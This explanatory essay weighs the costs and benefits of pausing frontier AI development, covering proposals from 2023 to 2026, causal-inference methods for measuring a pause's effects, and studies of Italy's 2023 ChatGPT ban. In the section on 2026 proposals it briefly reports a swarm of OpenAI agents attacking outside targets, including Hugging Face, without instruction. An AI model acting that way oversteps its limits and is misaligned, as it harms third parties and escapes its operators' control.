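# Evaluating the costs and benefits of a moratorium on AI development

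## What is a moratorium on AI development, and what would it cost or save?

A moratorium on AI development, or pause, is a temporary halt to a specified kind of AI work, by agreement or by law. Most proposals target frontier development, which means training AI models more capable than any that exist and doing the research that leads to them. Supporters want time to learn how to make such models safe before anyone builds them. Opponents argue that a pause would delay new medicines and economic growth, and that rivals might not stop. Both positions depend on quantities that nobody has measured directly, because measuring the effects of a pause requires knowing what would have happened without it.

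### What a moratorium could stop

Developers begin building a frontier model with pretraining, in which they feed a neural network a very large amount of text and other data and adjust its internal settings until it predicts that data well. This stage takes the most time and money and gives the model its basic abilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Further training on instructions, worked tasks and feedback turns the raw network into a usable assistant. The developer then tests the model, uses it internally and, if the tests go well enough, sells access to it. All of these steps require compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used for AI. Developers also use each new model to help build the next one, a practice called recursive self-improvement.

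A moratorium could stop the training of stronger models, their release, or the use of models that already exist. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, restricted itself a little at each of these points in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, paused the general release of new frontier models, and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Smaller research projects inside the company continued, according to UA.News. A moratorium could also restrict computing power. A March 2026 bill from the office of Vermont senator Bernie Sanders would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until further laws were in place. Data centres serve everyday use as well as training, so a long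 ban would eventually limit both.

Most proposals leave existing models alone. The Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the best-known call for a pause, says in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that systems already on the market would stay there. A possible exception is the bill that Sanders and the Texas congressman Greg Casar presented in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, and would have a new federal agency supervise the destruction of any such system. A regulator who read that definition broadly might apply it to models that people already use.

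The cost of a moratorium depends on whether it halts only training or also bans the use of existing models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that today's models bring benefits worth 100 a month and that their successors would bring 130. A six-month halt to training then costs six times 30, or 180. Banning use as well raises the cost to six times 130, or 780. Under the usual kind of moratorium, people lose improvements but keep the existing models, so evidence about people who lost access to a chatbot doesn't measure its cost. The figure of 180 is only a first approximation. Users keep finding better ways to use the old models, which lowers the cost. Every later model may also arrive late, which raises it, unless developers make up the time afterwards with compute that accumulated during the pause (a compute overhang).

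### The proposals, 2023 to 2026

The idea of a moratorium reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing it if the laboratories could not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would check. More than 27,000 people had signed by early May, but the laboratories went on training. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute suggested defining the limit by the amount of computation in a training run, and conceded that the governance work it had in mind would take longer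 than six months.

Anthropic in 2023, and Meta and OpenAI in 2025, promised to halt or pause if their safeguards could not keep up with their systems, according to a list later compiled by Sanders's Senate office. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research, should that become necessary. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, publishing as thezvi, stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation and not for a slowdown now. A little under half of the early signatures came from Anthropic employees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works there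 but was writing for himself, had called the same idea "building the brakes" that March in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026).

By September Amodei wanted to use them, gently. Two developments had persuaded him, wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had told them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Pacing, he insisted, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He preferred checkpoints, at which a model that reached a given capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance, according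 to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

Amodei also explained that he had seen little sense in the 2023 letter because the models of that time were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world. Studying them to solve the alignment problem (how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend) was, in his view, like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thought current models were worth studying, and that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a month's pause depends on which models researchers can study when it begins.

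Others wanted a halt. The Sanders–Casar bill would pause advanced development until a new federal agency had rules and review procedures in force, and would permanently ban superintelligence. It is unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). More than sixty civil society organisations and experts called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). In November, Krueger argued for a "hardwired pause" that works through the chips (*The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, 2026).

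On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. He still asked for legislation that would include a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve its successors, and for government power to block training or release. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

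The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded the next day. Its researcher Eli Lifland wanted to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then push hard for an international agreement. Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that development should resume only if that push failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei disagree largely about how long a slowdown needs to last. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years, far more than the American lead over China would allow.

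The same reply gives estimates of the delay from each of Amodei's measures. In the group's model, a 60-to-90-day waiting period starting in January 2027 delays the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic's 14-day version delays it by about two weeks if the company maintains it throughout the period of rapid progress. The six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, and no one has checked them against events, but they show why the stated length of a pause is a poor guide to its costs or benefits.

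Two further replies followed within days. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had signed the 2023 letter, wants a full stop. In September he had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in fog near the Grand Canyon. After seeing the 14 days, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, made a more useful objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's point about authoritarian states counts against a pause by America alone but not against one that includes every relevant party, and Amodei had not said whether he would reject that as well.

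### What belongs on each side

The main costs cited are usually delayed medical treatments and slower economic growth. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Statisticians can only estimate these costs, because they cannot count the treatments and output that would have appeared without a pause.

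A developer or country that pauses may also lose some of its lead, the number of months a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. In remarks that appear in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A lost lead is easier to observe than most effects of a pause because outsiders can test rival models on the same tasks before and after, though they can't test models that companies keep for internal use. Whether rivals would continue development during a pause is a separate dispute.

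Enforcement requires money and restricts liberty. Sanders and Casar would create a cabinet-level agency and set prison terms of up to 20 years. The public could see the budgets and prosecutions but not successful evasion. Carlsmith adds that algorithm research is harder to monitor than chips, and that better algorithms let people do more with any compute outside the regime, so a pause may become harder to enforce the longer it lasts. He also worries that international control would concentrate power. People would notice this, but perhaps only once it was difficult to undo.

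A pause might also never end. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter also promised to fight "to ensure we don't pause forever", according to thezvi. Anyone can check whether a law has an expiry date, and the Sanders–Casar pause has none; it would end when an agency was ready. But we can't observe the probability that a pause becomes permanent, because one that ended on time might have done so by luck, and one still in force might yet end.

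The main benefit of a moratorium, a lower risk of catastrophe, is the hardest effect to observe. Suppose a pause cut the chance of disaster from 10 per cent to 5. There was already a 90 per cent chance of no disaster without the pause, and researchers would see only one outcome, so the absence of a disaster would not show that the pause had worked. They can count incidents and near misses instead, but they would have to guess how those relate to a catastrophe.

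Time for safety research produces more observable results. Anthropic told the public that its delay had helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues, The Straits Times reported. That is the company's own count, and it covers work done rather than safety productivity, which is how much a given amount of such work lowers the chance of catastrophe. Observers can also see whether legislators used a pause to set up a regulator or an auditing system, though they can argue over whether the legislators would have done so anyway. They would learn whether the regulator could stop a dangerous model only when one appeared.

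### Words for measuring an effect

Measuring nearly every item above requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the pause. Researchers can't observe it, so they estimate it from a comparison group of people, firms, countries or fields that weren't restricted at the time. If everyone followed the pause, there would be no such group.

Where one exists, the simplest method is difference-in-differences. Take the change in the restricted group and subtract the change in the comparison group over the same period:

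effect = (restricted after − restricted before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose company A stops training for six months while company B continues. A's score on a test rises from 50 to 54, and B's rises from 48 to 58. A gained 4 points and B gained 10, so the pause reduced A's gain by an estimated 6 points. The method works even if the companies start at different scores, but it assumes that A would also have gained 10 points without the pause, which no one can verify directly.

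If no single company resembles A, researchers can compare it with a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of unrestricted companies. They choose the weights, such as 60 per cent B and 40 per cent C, so that the mix closely tracks A before the restriction. The gap between A and the mix afterwards is the estimate of the restriction's effect. The estimate is more believable if the two matched closely over a long earlier period, but AI companies have short histories.

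Both methods fail if the restriction also changes the comparison group, an effect called spillover. Suppose some of A's engineers leave for B during the pause and B speeds up as a result. Part of the 6-point gap then comes from B's speedup, so the estimate overstates what A lost. If B instead slows down because its competitor has stopped, the estimate understates A's loss.

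## Why is a pause that everyone observes so hard to evaluate?

Each developer has two possible outcomes in any period: what it would achieve if it paused, and what it would achieve if it carried on. For developer A, the effect of a pause is the difference between them:

effect = (A's outcome with a pause) − (A's outcome without one)

A either pauses or doesn't, so one of the two numbers is always unknown. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is not specific to AI. One of his examples is a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The school can record the child's score at the end, but nobody can know what the same child would have scored on the old course.

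Holland also stressed that a cause has an effect only relative to some alternative. A six-month pause probably costs more relative to full-speed development than relative to the checkpoints Amodei prefers, because checkpoints would also cause some delay. People who give different estimates of the cost may simply be comparing the pause with different alternatives.

Holland describes two general ways around the problem. A researcher can assume that a thing would have gone on behaving as it did before. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on assumes that the room would otherwise have stayed dark, which is reasonable unless the light was already flickering. Alternatively, a researcher can compare units that received the treatment with units that didn't, and estimate the average effect. Both methods depend on assumptions that researchers usually can't test.

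It is hard to tell from a developer's own record how fast it would have progressed without a pause. Its pace before the pause may be out of date by the time the pause begins, and its pace afterwards is a poor guide because it has had months to accumulate chips and ideas. The natural choice is therefore to compare it with developers that did not pause, if suitable ones exist.

### What makes a comparison group suitable

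Difference-in-differences assumes that, without the restriction, both groups would have gained equally on average. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, a 2022 review of the method, calls this the parallel trends assumption. The assumption fails when whatever made a company pause would have changed its progress even without the pause. For example, a company might pause because it had run short of ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blog post about a debate on pausing AI, notes that the companies most concerned about safety are the most likely to obey a pause. Those companies may also differ from the rest in what they research and how fast they would have advanced.

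The evaluation has to assume that nobody reacted to the pause before it began. The same review calls this "no anticipation" assumption "often hidden". It would be hard to satisfy for an AI pause, because governments and companies usually announce a pause in advance, and a developer can rush to finish a training run before it starts.

The pause must also not affect the comparison group, and no other event, such as a chip shortage, should affect one group more than the other at the same time. Even a randomised trial doesn't guarantee these conditions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the control group may use AI without permission, that effects can spread within teams, and that outside events can interfere.

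Abadie (2021), who helped develop the synthetic control method, advises against using it when no weighted mix of unrestricted units resembles the restricted one. This is a serious obstacle at the frontier of AI development. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so a mix of developers can never score higher than its best member. If the leading developer pauses, no mix of the others can match its score.

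### Two developers and four results

Suppose that developers A and B each gain 15 points a year on some index of AI capability. A then pauses for six months, makes no progress during that time, and gains only 7.5 points over the year. The true effect of the pause on A is −7.5 points. A researcher who can't observe this effect estimates it by subtracting B's gain from A's.

| What B does | A's gain | B's gain | Estimated effect | True effect on A |
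|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on unaffected | 7.5 | 15 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| Slows by 3, with no leader to chase | 7.5 | 12 | −4.5 | −7.5 |
| Speeds up by 3, by hiring A's staff | 7.5 | 18 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Pauses as well | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 |

A's loss is the same in every row, and only B's behaviour changes the estimate. The rule behind the table is

estimate = true effect − (change that the pause causes in B)

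*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) finds that when a treatment spills over onto the comparison group, it biases the estimate in the opposite direction to the spillover.

In AI, B could plausibly move in either direction. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader, because they copy techniques that American companies have already proved and train on the outputs of American models. The newsletter estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. A rival that depends so heavily on the leader might well slow down when the leader does. But Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* points out that AI companies can hire each other's workers and that fast followers may find techniques that put them in front.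 A researcher who sees only the estimate can't tell which effect has occurred, or whether the two have partly cancelled out.

Economists face the same difficulty with older data. To estimate how much reunification reduced West Germany's income per head, Abadie and colleagues compared the country with a "synthetic" West Germany, a weighted average of other countries that was 42 per cent Austria, with smaller shares of the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Abadie notes that reunification may also have hurt West Germany's neighbours, perhaps because West Germany diverted demand and investment from them to the East. Harm to those neighbours would be like B slowing by 3 in the company example, and would make the estimate a lower bound on the damage.

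Anticipation can distort the estimate even if B never reacts. Suppose A expects the pause and rushes 2 points of progress into the weeks before the year begins. A's starting score is then 2 points higher but its final score is unchanged, so its measured gain falls to 5.5 points. The estimate becomes −9.5, although the pause still set A back by only 7.5 points.

The last row of the table matters most for a moratorium. Both developers lost 7.5 points, but comparing them shows no loss. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) describes a similar failure, in which a contaminated control group pushes the measured difference towards zero and a researcher wrongly concludes that a programme did nothing. A pause that worked perfectly would produce this result everywhere. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* describes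 a global halt to frontier training that might last a decade or more, with no developer left outside it for comparison. If developers began pausing on different dates, those that had not yet paused would provide a comparison group for a while.

### Why a more distant comparison doesn't solve it

If a policy's effects spill over into nearby areas, a researcher can use areas further away for comparison. Butts shows how much this choice can matter using the example of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that gives businesses incentives to move into poor neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with places that had applied unsuccessfully, most of them far away, and found that the programme significantly reduced poverty. Another compared them with areas within 1,000 feet and found no statistically significant effect. Butts suggests that spillovers could explain both results, because the programme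 would have reduced poverty in the nearby areas too.

His remedy requires spillovers to fade with distance, and he says it fails when a shock spreads through the whole economy. Frontier developers sell to the same customers worldwide, recruit from the same small pool of researchers and depend on the same few chip suppliers, so it's hard to name one that a pause wouldn't affect. A small company in an unrelated market might be unaffected, but we could learn little from it about how OpenAI or Anthropic would have progressed without one.

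Another problem would remain even if B were a perfect comparison. Butts separates the effect of treating one unit alone from the effect of the whole programme. If A alone pauses, its customers can switch to B, so A may lose a great deal of money while users lose very little. If every developer pauses, A keeps its customers and users go without better models. A pause by one company can therefore overstate developers' losses from a general pause and understate everyone else's. Some smaller companies say a general pause would help the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere argues that a slowdown arranged among companies would lock in the advantage of those with the most compute and capital.

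### The dilemma of the unrestricted actor

If B does stay outside, researchers can measure what A loses by pausing, but B can also build the dangerous model that A has postponed. That may remove the benefit of A's pause. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent (Irving, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). A's pause would not protect it from such a catastrophe.

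How much benefit remains if only A pauses depends on where the danger comes from. Imagine that each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If both carry on, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. If A alone pauses, it is 5 per cent, so the pause removes nearly half the risk. Suppose instead that the danger begins when anyone reaches a certain capability, and that B will reach it two months after A would have. A's pause then only delays the danger by two months, though that could be valuable if someone uses the time well. Astral Codex Ten makes the pessimistic case that unless governments can enforce a pause on those who won't cooperate, it hurts the most safety-minded companies and gains nothing.

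Comparing A with B doesn't measure the benefit either. If B causes a global catastrophe, A suffers it too, so the difference between them is zero, just as it is if there is no catastrophe. The comparison would give the same result whether the pause had halved the risk or done nothing. Researchers could still compare harms that stay within one company, such as break-ins by its own AI agents, but they would have to assume some link between those harms and a catastrophe.

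The further the unrestricted actor, B, is behind A, the less risk it adds, but the less useful it is as a comparison. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, told NPR that its model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that far behind may be unable to cause the feared catastrophe. It is also more likely to rely on the leaders' discoveries and to slow when they do.

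There may be few close matches for comparison anyway. NPR reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft say they support slowing down, though they disagree about how. States might still race, although *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage.

### A catastrophe that doesn't happen

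A pause that included everyone would end the dilemma, but nobody could see the catastrophe it had prevented, if there was one.

A safe outcome is evidence of a kind, and it is possible to work out how much. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at 10 per cent, as Mekelberg reports in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that Hubinger is right and that the risk is zero, and suppose that development continues and the decade passes safely. Hubinger's figure gave that outcome a probability of 0.9, and the zero-risk view gave it a probability of 1. The updated chance that Hubinger was right is

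(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.47

Ten safe years have lowered this person's confidence in the risk estimate from 50 per cent to 47. It would take 28 consecutive safe decades, each with the same risk, to bring it below 5 per cent. A safe outcome is stronger evidence against a higher estimate. If the choice were between Irving's 50 per cent and zero, the same calculation would give 33 per cent. A safe outcome during a pause is weaker evidence, because people who believed in the danger also expected the pause to reduce it.

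Showing that a pause had reduced the risk would be harder still. An experiment would need more than 400 worlds with a pause and as many without to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 5, and we have only one world. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would survive to record it, so any historical record people could consult would show no extinction, however high the risk had been.

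### What researchers could still use

One substitute for a comparison group is the developer's own past. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, developed a method for policies that cover everyone at once. They use each individual's earlier record to forecast what would have happened without the policy, subtract the forecast from what did happen, and average the results. Individual forecasts can be far off, as long as the errors average out to zero. When A and B both pause, the forecast from their past is a gain of 15 points each. Each gains only 7.5, so the method correctly estimates an effect of −7.5 points, while comparing A with B gives an estimate of zero.

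The method fails if something unforecastable hits everyone after the policy starts. Suppose that, just as the pause began, an unexpected discovery would have raised the normal pace to 20 points a year. The developers work for half the year at the new pace and gain 10 points, so the pause's true effect is −10 points. The forecast still assumes a gain of 15, so the estimated effect is only −5. Such jumps are a real possibility in AI because developers use each model to help build the next. Botosaru and colleagues recommend pretending that the policy began earlier and checking whether the method finds an effect that can't be there. This can expose a forecasting rule that was already failing, but not a shock that arrived with the pause. The method also works best when it averages over many individuals, and there are only a few frontier developers.

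Restrictions in other fields offer a second kind of evidence. Some, such as American limits on stem cell research, left comparable researchers free to continue, so their effects are easier to estimate. But even a good estimate from biology can't establish that AI research would respond in the same way.

Economists who study universal policies usually use structural models, according to Botosaru and colleagues. These are sets of equations for how people or firms behave, which researchers can solve with and without the policy. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Under one pacing policy, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed, and the loss is 13 per cent of five years' services. Nobody could observe either risk directly, so the figures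 are only as good as Gan's assumptions, including how productive safety research is.

Simulations have the same limit. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) built an artificial market of AI developers, testers, customers, funders and regulators, partly because questions about how such a market would respond to different rules are counterfactual and hard to study with data. They present it as a way to generate hypotheses, not to make predictions. It would be sensible to treat a simulated pause the same way.

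Researchers can also calculate bounds instead of a single number. Bounds are the highest and lowest values that the data and some stated assumptions allow. *From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) summarises an approach by Charles Manski and John Pepper, which assumes a limit on how far the two groups' trends could have differed. A limit of zero gives the ordinary parallel trends assumption. Suppose the estimate for A and B is −7.5. If their trends might have differed by up to 2 points in either direction, and the pause might have changed B's progress by up to 3 in either direction, the true effect lies between −12.5 and −2.5. This range is wide but excludes zero, so A lost some progress if the limits are right. Anticipation makes the limits harder to choose. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) explains that a gap that opens before the pause may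 come from different trends, early reactions or both.

Even when everyone pauses, evaluators can put bounds on how much progress was lost. Suppose each developer gained 7.5 points during the year, and would have gained at least that much without the pause but no more than 30, which is twice the normal pace. The loss is then between 0 and 22.5 points. Someone who claims a loss of 40 would have to explain why developers would have progressed at more than three times the normal pace.

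Catastrophe is different because, if a pause passes safely, the data can't show whether the pause prevented one. The same period without a pause could have been either safe or catastrophic. Only an assumption about the size of the risk can narrow this down, and the size of the risk is what people disagreed about in the first place.

### Deciding without a comparison group

One objection is that this is too much to expect of a pause, because governments often make policy without a comparison group. Botosaru and colleagues list several policies that economists have studied even though they covered everyone at once, including Medicare (the American health insurance programme for older people), child care programmes and national trade agreements.

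The objection is right about the decision itself. Lawmakers need a reasonable expectation of what a policy will do, and they rarely have a measured effect before they vote. The objection is less convincing about what they could learn later. Medicare and trade agreements affect many people or firms, and hospital visits and exports happen every day, so changes in them show up in the records. A pause on frontier AI would directly restrict only a few developers, and its main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe that may happen once or never. The precedents give some hope of estimating how much a pause delayed progress, but very little hope of learning whether it prevented a catastrophe.

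People disagree about how to act when uncertainty won't go away. Irving argues that the deepest disputes about AI risk will remain open until it is too late to change course, so governments must act without settling them, and should pause now. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, also says that nobody may know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late, and that we must be able to act while uncertain. This is a good reply to anyone who wants proof before acting, but by itself it doesn't favour a pause, because continuing is also a choice made under uncertainty. Irving favours a pause because he thinks the risk is about even, though he doesn't claim that figure is precise. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million could accept everything he says about uncertainty and still choose to continue development.

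Many opponents of a pause think its supporters must show that its benefits clearly exceed its costs. They point out that societies don't halt most new technologies, and that a government owes people a justification for imposing a new rule that it doesn't owe for leaving them alone. They also distrust calculations that find a narrow advantage for a ban, because these tend to miss indirect effects. For example, a government that censors one foolish professor may frighten others who have something useful to say.

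Critics of this presumption reply that missing effects belong in the calculation. An analyst can add a rough allowance for them, widen the range of uncertainty, and favour a pause whenever its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost, even slightly. On their view, demanding a further margin would count the same worry twice. This seems right about indirect effects, but it doesn't address the moral point about compulsion, which would hold even if every estimate were accurate. Supporters of a pause can add that governments can lift it, whereas extinction is irreversible. That argument is strong if the pause does end, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

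Some invented numbers show when the burden of proof would change the decision. Suppose a pause costs 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1,000. If benefits only have to exceed costs, the pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. If benefits have to be ten times the costs, it must lower the chance by more than 1 point. Under both rules, someone who expects a reduction of 5 points would pause and someone who expects 0.01 would not. Their disagreement is about AI, so changing the burden of proof would not resolve it. The rule matters only for people whose estimates fall between 0.1 and 1. For example, someone might think a pause is equally likely to lower the risk by 2 points or, through a compute overhang or a lost lead, to raise it by 1. The average is a reduction of half a point, so this person would pause under the first rule but not the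 second.

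## What did Italy's ban on ChatGPT show?

In March 2023, a security flaw in ChatGPT let some users see other users' chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority then ordered OpenAI, the chatbot's developer, to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide sales. OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking visitors with Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

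Economists treated the ban as a natural experiment, an event that separates similar people into affected and unaffected groups without a researcher arranging it. People usually choose whether to use a chatbot, so users may be more skilled or more motivated than non-users. The ban took ChatGPT away from everyone in Italy at once, while neighbouring countries kept access and could serve as a comparison group. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) add in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the regulator acted on privacy grounds rather than in response to the economy, that no press report had predicted the ban, and that Italians were already using ChatGPT widely.

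France announced an investigation of ChatGPT on 11 April, Spain on 13 April and Germany on 24 April, so investors in those countries may have begun to expect bans too, which would make their firms a less reliable comparison. When Bertomeu and colleagues repeated their analysis using only British firms as the comparison, they got similar results on almost every measure.

### What happened to programmers' output

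Most of the evidence comes from GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing computer code, which records the time of every public change a programmer makes. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared programmers in Italy with those in Austria and France, more than 8,000 in all. They finished their first analysis before the ban ended, and reported that Italian output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

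The 50 per cent figure is the fall in the chance that a programmer published a release, a packaged version of a program for others to download. This is a much narrower measure than output. The chance was about 2.4 per cent a day, and the ban lowered it by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among programmers who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change in that group, and none of the four measures changed significantly among the other programmers. If the ban had no effect, eight independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive. These eight tests overlap, so that is only a rough guide, but the headline result is weak.

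Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and adds Spain to the comparison countries. It compares the four working days from 3 to 6 April with the same days of the previous week. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed fewer issues (logged bugs and requests).

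Programmers with newer accounts did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain shrank over the following days. There is weaker evidence that programmers with older accounts closed fewer issues, which is fairly routine work. When Kreitmeir and Raschky repeated the analysis with false start dates, one a week before the ban and one in the week before Easter 2022, they found no similar pattern.

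They suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise. In one experiment they cite, 52 per cent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. They also say that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. It followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after. It matched Italians with similar French and Portuguese programmers, then counted the projects each person started, the changes they saved (commits) and the changes they proposed to other people's projects. The total fell by 6.4 per cent in Italy during the ban, with a standard error that implies a range of roughly 2 to 10 per cent. Commits made up about nine-tenths of the total, so the result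 mostly reflects them.

Activity fell by 15.2 per cent among the least experienced programmers, the quarter who had joined GitHub most recently. It had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT returned. More experienced groups showed no significant change.

Bonabi and colleagues also credit access to ChatGPT with 9.6 per cent more knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. This claim is harder to accept because knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. The 9.6 per cent is the rise from the weeks before the ban to the weeks after it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods. Programmers may have been catching up on postponed reviews, or something else may have changed in May. A more relevant estimate is that Italians took up 8.4 per cent fewer new programming languages during the ban, but it is significant only at the looser 10 per cent level.

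| Study | Programmers | Compared with | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | over 8,000 | Austria, France | 27 March to 11 April | Releases down about 50% for two business days, in one group |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later version | over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | four working days before and after | No overall effect on output; newer users up about 10% at first |
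| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 16 weeks | Activity down 6.4%; newest users down 15.2% |

### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues' own weekly estimates don't support their explanation for why the earlier work found no overall loss. They suggest, plausibly, that four days may miss most of the effect because programmers design, write, test and revise over weeks. But the fall was largest in the first week, at 7.9 per cent, which covers the same days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. It was small and statistically insignificant in the next two weeks and reappeared, less certainly, in the fourth.

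The studies' different measures of output may explain more. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a programmer did anything productive on a given day. A programmer who saved ten changes on a Monday before the ban and eight on a Monday during it would count as active on both days, whereas Bonabi and colleagues would record a 20 per cent fall. Even this can't be the whole explanation, because Kreitmeir and Raschky say their results were broadly similar when they used counts instead.

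The two teams also define inexperience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky count anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later as less experienced, which is about half the sample and includes people with six years on the site. Bonabi and colleagues looked at the newest quarter. ChatGPT could have helped complete beginners while slowing people who knew a little more, though neither team tested this.

Studies of the ban disagree about which rival chatbots Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained accessible. According to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard did not reach Europe until July 2023 and Claude until May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. Both teams that studied programmers agree that GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, remained available. To see whether people had switched to it,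 Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot supported with projects in languages it didn't. Activity fell by 5.2 per cent in the supported languages and by 8.5 per cent in the others. They call these effects similar. The gap could be chance, but it is also consistent with some programmers having switched to Copilot.

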